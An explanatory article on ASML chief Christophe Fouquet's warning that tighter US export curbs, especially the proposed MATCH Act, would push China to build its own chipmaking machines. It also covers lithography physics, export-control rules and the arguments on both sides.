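# ASML's warning that US export curbs push China to build its own chipmaking machines

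## Chipmaking machines and the limits on selling them to China

In autumn 2026 Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of the Dutch company ASML, warned that if the US limited sales of chipmaking machines to China too much, China would be driven to build its own and create a strong competitor. He was arguing against the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act), a bill in the US Congress that would end sales and repairs of many ASML machines in China.

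### Printing a chip

A microchip is a stack of patterned layers on a disc of silicon, called a wafer. Lithography prints the pattern for each layer. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes a lithography machine as essentially a projector. Light passes through a mask that carries the pattern of one layer, and the optics shrink the image, usually to a quarter of its size, and focus it on a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. Advanced models are scanners, which expose one small field of the wafer at a time. After each layer is printed, other machines etch the pattern into the material below or deposit new material on top, and the wafer returns for its next layer. This cycle repeats dozens of times.

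A scanner's resolution is the finest pattern it can print in a single exposure. Its overlay is how precisely one pattern lines up with the one beneath it, measured in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Governments use these two numbers to set their export limits.

The three companies outside China that make the machines are ASML and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. Most of what they sell is deep ultraviolet (DUV) equipment, which uses light with a wavelength of 193 or 248 nanometres. The most capable DUV machines, called immersion machines, keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Nikon competes with ASML in immersion machines, while Canon sells only older types for coarser patterns. DUV machines print most of the layers even in the newest chips, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*. Chipmakers print the few finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light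 of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML sells EUV machines.

ASML has that market to itself because the physics is so difficult. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so an EUV scanner works in a vacuum and steers its light with mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin some 50,000 times a second. Nikon and Canon both worked on the technology and gave up. ASML kept going, with money from Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and in 2013 it bought Cymer, the San Diego company that was developing the light source. It didn't ship the first system meant for high-volume manufacturing until 2018. ASML also depends on the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, its sole supplier of lenses and mirrors under an exclusive arrangement, and tells its shareholders that losing Zeiss would in effect put it out of business. Anyone who wants to copy the machine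 has to copy much of this supply chain too, which ASML says includes 5,100 suppliers.

### What one exposure can print

The finest pattern a scanner can print follows from a formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a regular grid, so roughly the width of one line. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect and focus. It cannot exceed 1 in air. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, immersion machines reach 1.35 by using water, which bends light more strongly than air does, and their optics stand more than 1.2 metres tall and weigh over a tonne.

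The remaining term, k1, covers everything a chipmaker can do with the illumination, the mask and the coating to sharpen the image. ASML puts its lowest physically possible value at 0.25. The mask splits light into several beams, and the optics must catch at least two of them to form an image of lines. Below 0.25, the optics can catch only one, even with the best-aimed light.

If k1 is 0.3, which is demanding but realistic, the smallest feature an immersion DUV machine can print in a single exposure is 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 43 nanometres. For a standard EUV machine, it is 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33, or about 12 nanometres. ASML also sells a newer type of EUV machine with a numerical aperture of 0.55.

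| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.3 | Half-pitch at the limit, k1 = 0.25 | ASML's published resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 43 nm | 36 nm | 38 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 12 nm | 10 nm | 13 nm |
| EUV, high aperture | 13.5 | 0.55 | 7 nm | 6 nm | 8 nm |

The published figures are close to the calculated ones. Immersion DUV's published 38 nanometres implies a k1 of about 0.27, which is very near the limit, while the k1 for standard EUV is about 0.32. Better technique can therefore still improve EUV's resolution somewhat, but immersion DUV has almost no room left, because a single exposure with 193-nanometre light cannot go below 36 nanometres.

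The process name "7-nanometre" does not refer to any actual dimension of a chip. The tightest wires in such a chip are about 40 nanometres apart, measured centre to centre, which gives a half-pitch of 20 nanometres. A single EUV exposure can comfortably print wires this close together, but a single immersion exposure cannot.

### Getting round the limit

Chipmakers made 7-nanometre chips before they had EUV in production, as TSMC did in 2018. They used multiple patterning, which builds one fine layer from several exposures or added process steps. A common version is self-aligned double patterning.

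1. The scanner prints a grid of lines at its limit, one line every 76 nanometres.
2. An etching machine carves those lines into a temporary layer and trims each to 19 nanometres wide.
3. A deposition machine coats everything with an even film, also 19 nanometres thick, which runs over the tops of the lines and down their sides.
4. A second etch, aimed straight down, strips the film from the flat surfaces. It leaves a thin wall on each side of every line.
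5. A third etch removes the original lines. Two walls now stand where there was one line, so the grid has a half-pitch of 19 nanometres instead of 38.
6. The scanner exposes the wafer again through another mask, to mark where the walls must have breaks, and a last etch transfers the finished pattern into the chip.

Repeating steps 3 to 5, with the walls now serving as the lines, halves the spacing again to about 9.5 nanometres, which is finer than a standard EUV machine prints in one exposure. The 193-nanometre wavelength of DUV light therefore doesn't set a hard limit on how fine a grid a chipmaker can produce. The obstacles are cost, error and the difficulty of making anything more complicated than a grid.

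Much of the error comes from overlay. In a simpler variant, the scanner prints half of the lines and, after an etch, prints the other half in the gaps. If the second set lands 2.4 nanometres off, a 19-nanometre gap narrows by about an eighth. The self-aligned version avoids some of this error because the thickness of the film sets the spacing, but the breaks in step 6 still have to fall on the right wall and miss its neighbour. Two immersion scanners with the same resolution may therefore differ a good deal in how fine a chip they can usefully make.

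Multiple patterning makes chips more expensive to produce. A factory that exposes a layer three times needs about three times the scanner capacity for that layer, along with more masks, etching and deposition. Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, also falls. Suppose that multiple patterning adds 30 steps and that each step leaves 99.5% of the chips unharmed. About 86% of the chips survive all 30 steps (0.995 to the 30th power), which raises the cost of each working chip by about 16%, not counting the cost of the steps themselves. At 99% per step, only 74% survive. These figures are illustrative, and real defects are less evenly spread, but they show why small differences in a machine's precision or maintenance matter so much in multiple patterning.

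Intel's 10-nanometre process, which relied on heavy multiple patterning with DUV, came years late, and the company's chief executive at the time partly blamed the technique. ASML markets EUV as a way to avoid multiple patterning, with one exposure per layer, fewer masks, fewer steps and better yield. It has also sold DUV machines for multiple patterning. ASML wrote in its product brief for one immersion scanner, the NXT:1980Di, that the machine "addresses multiple patterning requirements", as quoted in Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines*. That scanner later became one of the main subjects of dispute between Washington and The Hague.

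### The rules since 2019

An export control requires sellers to get a licence, which the government may refuse, before selling certain goods abroad. EUV machines have long needed such a licence. Well before the current dispute, the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty countries keep a common list of sensitive goods, covered lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China at the last minute, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) from the Dutch news site IO+. No EUV machine has gone to China since. Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy.

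On 7 October 2022 the United States extended its export controls from particular Chinese companies to all Chinese plants that made advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, began to require licences for American equipment bound for these plants. The rule applied to plants making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, DRAM (the working memory of computers) with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, or flash storage with 128 layers or more. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to support such plants, even when the equipment was foreign, though a Dutch engineer could still repair a Dutch scanner there. ASML still lists this restriction on Americans among the risks to its business.

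Companies in allied countries could still supply equipment that the American rule restricted, so Washington pressed Japan and the Netherlands to add their own controls. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including advanced lithography machines, to its control list from 23 July 2023. The Dutch order followed on 1 September, published in the government gazette, the Staatscourant, as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). It requires a licence to export EUV machines, and any DUV machine that has both a resolution of 45 nanometres or less and an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less.

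The first condition depends on the value of k1 in the resolution formula. The Dutch order uses a k1 of 0.25, which gives an immersion scanner a calculated resolution of 36 nanometres, well within the 45-nanometre limit. The older Wassenaar text had the same limit but a k1 of 0.35, which puts the same scanner at 50 nanometres and outside it. By changing this constant, the Dutch government made all immersion scanners meet the condition while still excluding every dry DUV machine, because the calculated figure cannot fall below 48 nanometres without water. The overlay condition then narrowed the controls to the best immersion scanners, those most useful for multiple patterning, which in ASML's catalogue are the NXT:2000i and later models.

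The order names no country. In *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), the Government of the Netherlands called it "country-neutral" and gave the military uses of advanced chips as its reason. But Van Gerven reported in *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* that everyone expected the government to refuse applications for Chinese customers, and ASML told those customers not to count on deliveries from 2024. The order also lets the government withdraw existing licences for reasons of foreign or security policy. Before 2024, it partly revoked one for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which ASML disclosed on New Year's Day in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

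The US government thought the Dutch limit was too lenient. On 17 October 2023, BIS published rules that extended controls to a less advanced class of machine, immersion scanners with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, when they were bound for advanced Chinese plants. The rules covered ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i. ASML now needed a US licence to ship certain Dutch machines from Veldhoven to China because of any American parts they contained.

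The Dutch government took over that decision in September 2024. The new order, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), applies the Dutch licence requirement to the same overlay range, from 1.50 to 2.40 nanometres. It is broader than the American rule, since it covers every destination outside the EU and every kind of factory, but its practical effect was probably modest. Officials expected nine applications at first and five a year after that. In *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the Government of the Netherlands promised to judge each case separately and said the measure was "not an export ban". ASML called it a technical change in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) and expected no effect on its finances.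 A month later, van Gerven (2024), in *ASML CEO sets heart on more assertive EU*, summarised the restrictions as no EUV for China and no top DUV machines for certain Chinese factories.

The next American package, in December 2024, partly targeted China's own toolmakers. BIS added 140 entities to its Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that suppliers may not serve without a licence. Many of them make chipmaking equipment. One, Dongfang Jingyuan, is a rival in lithography software that ASML had accused of stealing trade secrets, according to a report reposted on SemiWiki as *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*. In September 2025 BIS extended the same restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended that rule within six weeks as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension was to last until 9 November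 2026 unless BIS extended it, according to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) by the law firm Skadden.

Since 1 April 2025, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) has also required a Dutch export licence for certain machines that measure overlay or find defects, for software that optimises DUV masks, and for equipment designed to raise a controlled scanner's output by 1% or more. Even small gains in output matter when chipmakers rely on repeated exposures, which tie up scanners, because extra wafers per hour are then worth nearly as much as extra scanners.

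In November 2025 the EU added immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better to the control list that binds all member states, and the Dutch government removed them from its own list. The Dutch government can therefore no longer drop the licence requirement for the best DUV machines by itself, though it still decides on each application. Scanners with an overlay from 1.50 to 2.40 nanometres remain under Dutch control only, through the *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), published in the Staatscourant.

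The newest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, begins with changes that concern access to advanced chips, for instance through data centres that serve Chinese companies, rather than lithography machines.

### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

ASML builds its scanners in the Netherlands and ships them from there. American export law can still apply to them in two ways, which press reports often conflate.

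One rule applies American controls to a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25% for goods going to China. In October 2023 BIS cut that share to zero for the NXT:1970i and 1980i when they were headed for advanced Chinese plants, so a single controlled American component was enough. It exempted machines that the exporting country controls itself. The Dutch order of September 2024 met that condition, so ASML could cite the American regulations as its reason for applying for licences in The Hague instead of Washington.

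The other route is the foreign direct product rule, and it needs no American part in the machine. It extends American controls to foreign-made goods that depend on US technology, in roughly these steps:

1. BIS specifies a kind of product and the destinations or buyers it is concerned about.
2. It asks whether the product comes directly from American technology or software, or from a plant whose essential equipment does. In the version for chipmaking machines, it is enough that the machine contains a chip made in that way.
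3. If so, anyone who ships the product to those buyers needs a licence from BIS, whatever the nationality of the seller and wherever the goods start out.

A scanner contains many chips, and almost every chip factory in the world uses some American equipment, so hardly any modern machine could fail the test in step 2. ASML is more exposed than most companies because its light sources come from San Diego. It would also struggle to ignore a BIS order, since the United States could cut off those light sources and prosecute ASML's American subsidiaries.

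In 2020 the United States used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In December 2024 it wrote a version for chipmaking machines bound for China, but exempted some thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, on the understanding that they would run their own controls. Washington therefore already has the legal means to restrict ASML's sales to China, and could use them by withdrawing the exemption.

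The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress on 2 April 2026, would put a deadline on that exemption. Allies would have 150 days to match American restrictions, after which BIS would have to extend its jurisdiction to their machines, according to *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement of the bill by the Washington advocacy group FDD Action. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of the bill on 22 April in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

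### What ASML may sell and service now

About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past thirty years are still in use, and they need spare parts, software updates and engineers. More than 300 DUV machines are running in Chinese factories, according to an estimate given by IO+. Before September 2023, ASML could maintain such machines without a licence, the Dutch trade publication Computable reported at the time. Now the controls on a scanner also cover its specially designed parts and the software and technology for its "use", which in EU law includes maintenance and repair. ASML still services its DUV machines in China, but governments decide whether it can service the controlled models.

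The table gives the position in early December 2026, with the MATCH Act not in force.

| Machine | New sales to China | Servicing in China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV, all models | No. The Dutch government has never allowed one | None there to service |
| Immersion DUV, overlay 1.50 nm or better (NXT:2000i and later) | Only with a licence under the EU list; refusal likely, above all for advanced factories | Allowed, but controlled parts, software and technology need a licence |
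| Immersion DUV, overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm (NXT:1970i, 1980i) | Only with a Dutch licence, case by case | As above, under the Dutch list |
| Dry DUV | Yes, with no licence for the machine type as such | Yes |
| Any machine, if the buyer is on the US Entity List or runs an advanced factory | American-made items need a US licence, on top of the rules above | American parts need a US licence; at advanced factories American staff do too |

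## ASML's case: tighter curbs create a rival

ASML still sells DUV machines and maintenance to China, and the MATCH Act would end much of both. Fouquet's main argument against the bill is that if China can't buy the machines, it will learn to make them.

### What Fouquet and Dassen said

The best-known version of the warning comes from Fouquet's interview with the Financial Times, reported on 28 September 2026. The Russian agency Sputnik relayed it in Chinese a day later, in *阿斯麦公司总裁：对技术出口施加过度限制将使中国更加强大* (2026). Fouquet accepted that governments may have legitimate reasons to restrict certain technologies. But he said excessive limits would have the opposite of their intended effect, because people left without hope work faster on their own technology and may at some point become a strong competitor. News outlets in several countries were still repeating the remarks in early October.

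Fouquet had made the same point in Antwerp on 20 May, seven weeks after members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act. He told Reuters reporter Toby Sterling to imagine being put in a desert and told there would be no more food, then asked, "how long does it take you to make your own garden?" He called it "a matter of survival".

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, told reporters on 14 October that passing the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology. Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, relayed the remark from Reuters for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. ASML had just published its quarterly results, and Fouquet said on the earnings call that Chinese demand for chipmaking equipment remained strong and that new factories there should support it in 2027 and beyond.

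Fouquet returned to the subject on 25 November on "Future Proof", a programme from the news site Semafor. The Chinese portal ifeng summarised the interview in *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！* (2026). Fouquet said export controls should protect the most advanced technology, but shutting a country out of the global supply chain altogether would only make it redouble its own efforts. He also said ASML had held close to 100% of China's lithography market for nearly thirty years. He was presumably referring to more advanced machines, since Nikon and Canon also sell lithography machines to China.

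His earlier complaints about the curbs were mostly about Washington's motives and Europe's right to make its own decisions. In September 2024 he told an investor conference in New York that the restrictions had become more "economically motivated" over time. A month later he asked, "what is right for the Netherlands? What is right for Europe?", according to Bloomberg's *ASML Chief Sees US Pushing for More China Chip Restrictions* (2024). In March 2025 he told the Economist that Europe "shouldn't be dictated by anyone else". Van Gerven (2025), in *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*, judged him more outspoken on the subject than his predecessor, Peter Wennink. He now argues first from the curbs' consequences, which could persuade someone in Washington who doesn't care about European autonomy.

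### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments have good reasons to withhold some technology from China, above all the most advanced.
2. A chipmaker that can buy a proven machine has little reason to replace its supplier with an unproven one.
3. A chipmaker that expects to lose its supplier has a strong reason to look for another, however poor the alternative is at first.
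4. With customers who need them that badly, Chinese toolmakers will in time build machines good enough to replace the ones China can't buy.
5. Western governments can't restrict the sale of Chinese machines or cut off their servicing.
6. So beyond some point, tighter limits leave the West with less control over China's chipmaking, and ASML with a competitor.

Fouquet's conclusion that tighter curbs would create a rival assumes that Chinese toolmakers would succeed, which he tends to leave unstated. They might fail, and the dispute is over how long success would take.

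The claim about buyers is the most solid part, because a new scanner can cost a factory far more than its purchase price. Suppose that 86% of chips work when made with ASML's machine and 74% with a Chinese one, as in the earlier illustration of multiple patterning. A factory that picks the Chinese machine loses about one working chip in seven. It would accept that only for a very large discount or for patriotic reasons. But if the factory can no longer buy ASML's machine, its choice is between the Chinese machine and none, and the Chinese machine is clearly better.

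Engineers find most of a scanner's faults by running it on real wafers in a working factory, day after day. As long as ASML can deliver, a Chinese toolmaker struggles to find a chipmaker willing to put up with those faults, and each chipmaker would prefer that another went first. A ban would remove both problems, because every advanced factory in China would have to use the domestic machine and help improve it.

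How much a ban would add is less obvious, because the expectation of losing access can be enough. Suppose that bringing a domestic scanner up to standard would cost a chipmaker an amount C, in ruined wafers and engineers' time, and that losing ASML with no substitute ready would cost it L. If p is the probability of a cut-off, backing the domestic machine pays when

p × L > C, or in other words p > C ÷ L.

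If a cut-off would cost a chipmaker twenty times as much as paying for a domestic machine as insurance, a 5% chance of a cut-off is enough to justify the payment. After the restrictions of 2019, 2022 and 2023, probably few Chinese chipmakers still put the risk below 5%. On this reasoning, most of the restraint that Fouquet wants to preserve has probably gone, and the MATCH Act would speed up an effort already under way. The effect could still be large, because having to run a factory with a domestic machine is much more demanding than paying for one as insurance.

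The same reasoning explains why Fouquet keeps asking for stable rules as well as looser ones. In Antwerp, he called for more consistent export rules, and at the 2024 investor conference he said businesses wanted "a bit of clarity, a bit of stability", as TechCentral reported. Selling older machines to China discourages a rival only if Chinese buyers believe the sales will continue. Neither ASML nor the Dutch government can promise that they will, because Congress could pass a new restriction in any session.

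ASML's argument is about its customers, the chipmakers, who want the best machine at the lowest cost. But if the Chinese state regards dependence on foreign tools as a danger in itself, it may pay for domestic ones however reliably ASML delivers. Global Times' *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026) presents Fouquet's warning as proof that the curbs backfire. Yet it also quotes Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, as saying of China's technological independence that "with or without external blockades, this goal will be achieved". If Liu is right, ASML would face a Chinese rival in any case, and the curbs affect only when it arrives.

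Each ASML machine sold gives the West some influence over the factory that buys it, because the machine keeps needing parts and software, which for the controlled models require a Dutch licence. A Chinese scanner would give the West no such influence, and China could sell it to anyone. If Western governments stop the servicing, as the MATCH Act would have them do, they can hurt Chinese factories badly, but only once, because afterwards no Chinese buyer will depend on a Western supplier if it can avoid it. Yet the influence is worth rather little if Western governments never use it.

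### The generation gap

Instead of a ban, Fouquet proposes to keep selling China older machines while withholding the newest. He explained the idea in early May 2026 in an interview with the technology site TechCrunch, *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet on his company's monopoly* (2026). The interviewer brought up Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chip company Nvidia, who thinks the best and latest technology should stay closer to home. Fouquet agreed, saying that "you can keep a technological advantage by maintaining a generation gap", according to AIChief, which reposted that part of the interview. He said Nvidia sells chips a few generations old, which keeps it in business abroad without giving away a strong advantage. He wanted the same approach for ASML, which was shipping China a tool it first shipped in 2015.

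It is hard to tell how wide he wants the gap to be. In the published interview he puts Nvidia's gap at about eight generations and ASML's at "two or three". Two weeks later he told Sterling that the DUV machines ASML sells to China use technology from eight chip generations ago. Either he misspoke in the first interview or someone swapped the numbers, because "two or three" fits his description of Nvidia much better. If so, he was complaining that ASML has to stay eight generations back while Nvidia has to stay only two or three. When he then said there was "room for rationalization", he would have been asking for looser rules than today's. That would go further than his warnings about the MATCH Act, which at most justify leaving the rules alone.

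Eight generations is also a generous count. Since its 16-nanometre chips of 2015, TSMC has introduced five main processes, at 10, 7, 5, 3 and 2 nanometres, so Fouquet must be including intermediate versions. More seriously, a machine's age is a poor guide to what its owner can make with it. The tool from 2015 is presumably the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with immersion machines of that period. A Chinese factory with the same scanner has equipment that is eleven years behind, but its chips may be less far behind, depending on how much cost and how low a yield it can bear.

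A limit based on a generation gap could also move over time, unlike the present limits. The Dutch and European rules use fixed values for resolution and overlay, so each time ASML improves its best machines, the ones China can buy without much trouble fall further behind. If governments instead kept the gap constant, every machine would become available to China once it was old enough. With a gap of eleven years, China could buy the first EUV models for volume production before 2030, or sooner with a narrower gap. Fouquet may well want to treat EUV as a separate case, since he says that controls should protect the most advanced technology, but anyone who turned his idea into a regulation would have to decide whether the limit moves.

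Nvidia is an imperfect model for ASML. An AI chip becomes obsolete after some years, whereas a scanner makes new chips for decades, so an old scanner adds more to a country's industry than an old chip does. But a scanner's owner still needs the supplier's help, while a chip's owner mostly doesn't, so the Dutch government has more influence after an ASML sale than the US government has after an Nvidia sale. Selling older chips also hasn't kept Nvidia its customers in China. Huang told CNBC in May 2026 that Nvidia had "largely" handed China's AI chip market to Huawei, Global Times reported, and that Chinese chip companies were doing well "because we've evacuated that market". This supports Fouquet's view that local suppliers take over when a foreign one has to leave. It also suggests that selling older products can fail to hold a market once buyers have learned to distrust the supply. However,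 Huawei had already been designing AI chips for years, and a scanner is much harder to replace than an AI chip.

### A long lead and a looming rival

Fouquet has often described ASML's lead as enormous. In July 2024 he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that China's chip technology was a decade behind and that the country would struggle to recreate EUV machines (Fortune, 2024). In 2025 he described a similar lag. In the headline of TechCrunch's May 2026 interview, he says no one is coming for ASML, and he used the image of the desert and the garden when speaking to Reuters the same month. The claim that no one is coming seems hard to reconcile with the warning that China is about to become a strong competitor.

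Part of the answer is that he was talking about different machines. The TechCrunch question was about Substrate, an American startup that says it can build a rival to ASML's most advanced equipment. He replied that making an image is only a starting point, because a chipmaker needs to reproduce it in huge quantities, cheaply, fast and with nanometre accuracy. ASML made its first EUV image thirty years ago and needed another twenty years to develop a manufacturing system. If China needed as long, an early Chinese EUV prototype would be no threat to ASML until the 2040s. But the MATCH Act concerns DUV, an older technology in which China has much less catching up to do. One can consistently believe that China is far from copying an EUV machine and fairly close to building a usable immersion scanner.

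The technologies behind DUV and EUV machines overlap. Fouquet told TechCrunch that ASML could build an EUV machine only because 80% of it already existed in the knowledge and products the company had built up over the years. The large missing piece was the light source. Those earlier products were DUV machines, so a Chinese company that learned to build a good immersion scanner, with its precise stages, sensors and software, would have much of what it needs for EUV too. This strengthens Fouquet's case, because a ban on DUV sales might then weaken the lead in EUV, which Washington most wants to keep. The 80% is a round number from an interview, and a Chinese company would have to find its own substitute for Zeiss's mirrors, so the figure is only a rough guide.

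The lead in EUV also depends on the machines staying out of China. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department told ASML in June 2026 that it suspected one had reached China. ASML responded with an inventory of 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired, none of them in mainland China, and Fouquet said on "Future Proof" that the company knows where each one is and how it is running, as ifeng reported. If his account of the twenty years between a picture and a product is right, even a smuggled machine would shorten the work only somewhat. Its owners could take it apart and measure the pieces, but they would still have to find or train suppliers able to make them.

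A ten-year lead is compatible with a strong competitor in ten years, and ASML plans that far ahead. Fouquet said the company had designed its newest EUV machines "for the next 10, 20 years". A government worried about AI may look at a much shorter period. Someone could accept that a ban would bring forward a Chinese rival from, say, 2040 to 2034, and still support it because it would hold back China's chip production in 2028. To rebut this position, which his warning doesn't do, Fouquet would have to show either that the rival would come within a few years or that a ban would do China little harm in the meantime.

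Some of Fouquet's own words support the ban's defenders. At the investor conference in September 2024, he said that Chinese advances in chipmaking were slowing because of the restrictions already in place. He therefore regarded the curbs as effective, at least in the short run, at what mattered most to their designers. It doesn't follow that more restrictions would slow those advances further. His remark is also consistent with his later warning, because making chips and making machines are different industries. A curb can set back China's chipmakers immediately by taking away good equipment, and help its toolmakers over time by giving them customers.

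His charge that the curbs were "economically motivated" is consistent with the rest of his case. He said it was "getting harder and harder" to justify the restrictions by national security, and he can believe that of the later measures while accepting the ban on EUV. Washington's motives also have no bearing on whether the curbs backfire. A Chinese factory that loses its supplier has the same reason to find another whether Washington feared China's army or wanted to protect American industry.

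The line between legitimate and excessive restriction remains unclear. Fouquet accepts controls on the most advanced technology, but the reasoning about lost access applies to EUV as much as to DUV, since Chinese chipmakers that can never buy an EUV machine have every reason to support a domestic one. The best defence of his position is probably that a seller should withhold what the customer can't copy for a very long time and keep selling what the customer could copy fairly soon. This rule is sensible and would explain why EUV and DUV deserve different treatment, but it makes the case depend on how soon China could copy DUV machines. If China could build a good immersion scanner next year, a ban would achieve little and ASML would lose its market anyway, whereas if China needed fifteen years, the ban would hurt it for most of that time and the warning would lose its urgency. Fouquet's argument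 is strongest between these extremes, when the rival is near enough to matter but far enough away that continued sales could discourage it.

### ASML's stake in the argument

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, so Fouquet and Dassen have an obvious reason to oppose the bill. As company officers, they would be expected to oppose it even if they thought it would work. Their emphasis has also changed with the circumstances. In 2024 Fouquet told investors, who worry about competition, that China was slowing down, but in 2026, with the bill before Congress, he and Dassen are telling the press that China could speed up. After leaving ASML, Wennink complained that lobbying against the curbs had earned him a reputation in Washington as a "friend" of China, although according to Fortune he had also gone to high-ranking Chinese politicians to protect ASML's intellectual property.

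ASML's commercial interest does not show that its argument is wrong. It is a reason to distrust claims that rest on the company's word, but not to reject an inference that anyone can check. The idea that buyers avoid unproven machines until they can't get proven ones would be just as plausible if an opponent of ASML had said it. ASML's factual claims, such as its share of the Chinese market or how quickly its Chinese customers would switch, do rest on its word. ASML probably knows more about those customers than anyone else outside China, which makes its evidence valuable but hard to verify. Independent evidence on what Chinese toolmakers can build, and when they began to build it, is therefore more useful than further interviews with Fouquet.

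ASML's interest in preventing a Chinese rival also differs from Washington's. ASML could lose most of its sales in China to a Chinese scanner that was clearly worse than its own but good enough for Chinese factories with no other choice. The United States might be content with that outcome, since those factories would produce fewer and more expensive chips than they do with Dutch machines.

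## The case for tighter curbs and the MATCH Act

Supporters of the MATCH Act agree with Fouquet that China wants to build its own chipmaking machines. They expect China to build them however much ASML sells there, so they think the West should stop helping in the meantime.

### Why supporters want to act now

If Beijing means to replace ASML as soon as it can, selling it ASML's machines won't persuade it to slow down, and will only let China make more and better chips until the replacement is ready. China was already funding a domestic scanner in the 2000s, long before the first curbs, which is at least consistent with this view. If so, the West will lose the Chinese market with or without curbs, and can only decide how many machines China gets first.

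Supporters also think Western machines help China develop its own. Chiu (2026) argues in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that China's new immersion tools are not yet ready for production, but that continued servicing by allied and American companies speeds up their progress. A new Chinese scanner can start by printing a few of a chip's dozens of layers. If ASML's machines print the rest reliably, engineers can trace a fault to the layers the Chinese machine printed. They can also run the same pattern through both machines and measure the difference. Both would be harder if ASML's machines were failing for lack of servicing.

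This counts against Fouquet's point that chipmakers with good machines won't bother with bad ones. Both effects are probably real. A well-equipped factory has less reason to test a Chinese scanner but is a better place to do it. If the state can tell its chipmakers to run the tests, their reluctance matters less, and Chiu's effect is likely to be larger.

Lithography is also easier to control than most technology. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and one of the bill's two lead senators, wants to keep China from getting "chokepoint" equipment that it cannot build itself, according to *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), a release from Kim's office. ASML and Nikon are the only companies outside China that sell immersion scanners, so two governments can stop the trade. The machines are huge, and buyers need the supplier's engineers to install them and its parts to keep them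 running. AI chips are much easier to smuggle because they are small and pass through many resellers. When the Commerce Department suspected in June that an EUV machine had reached China, ASML could respond by counting its machines, which Nvidia could hardly do with its chips.

The other lead senator, Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts, called the present rules "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions" and said Beijing bypasses them with front companies (Office of Sen. Pete Ricketts, 2026). For instance, a chipmaker might order a scanner for a factory that officially makes older chips, or order through a subsidiary that is not on any list. Under a countrywide ban, officials would no longer need to find out who was really buying.

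Ricketts's description fits the American rules better than the Dutch ones, which already require a licence for immersion scanners with an overlay of 2.40 nanometres or less, whoever the buyer is. But the Dutch government decides case by case, and if the 2015 tool that Fouquet says ASML is shipping to China is the NXT:1980Di, it must be approving at least some applications.

The last part of the case concerns timing. The bill's opening findings describe AI as "transforming military affairs and the balance of power". If so, a few years' delay now could be worth a stronger Chinese industry later. Suppose a ban costs China 30 units of chip output a year for six years. It also brings forward a good Chinese scanner, which leaves China 20 units a year better off for the twelve years after that. China loses 180 units and gains 240, so on a plain count the ban backfires. But now let each year count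 for only a fraction x of the year before. The ban is worth it if

30 × (1 + x + … + x⁵) > 20 × (x⁶ + … + x¹⁷),

which holds when x is below about 0.97. In other words, the ban comes out ahead if each year matters just over 3% less than the one before. If each matters 15% less, the early loss outweighs the later gain by nearly three to one. The numbers are invented, and someone who expects AI to matter most in the late 2030s should apply the weights the other way round, and would then find the ban a bad bargain.

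### Which machines and factories the bill covers

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the House bill, H.R. 8170, on 2 April 2026 with ten cosponsors, five from each party. Ricketts and Kim introduced the Senate version, S. 4281, on 13 April, with the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and the Republican Jim Risch. Baumgartner then rewrote the House bill for the committee meeting of 22 April. All three texts restrict particular equipment going anywhere in China, as well as anything that particular factories want to buy.

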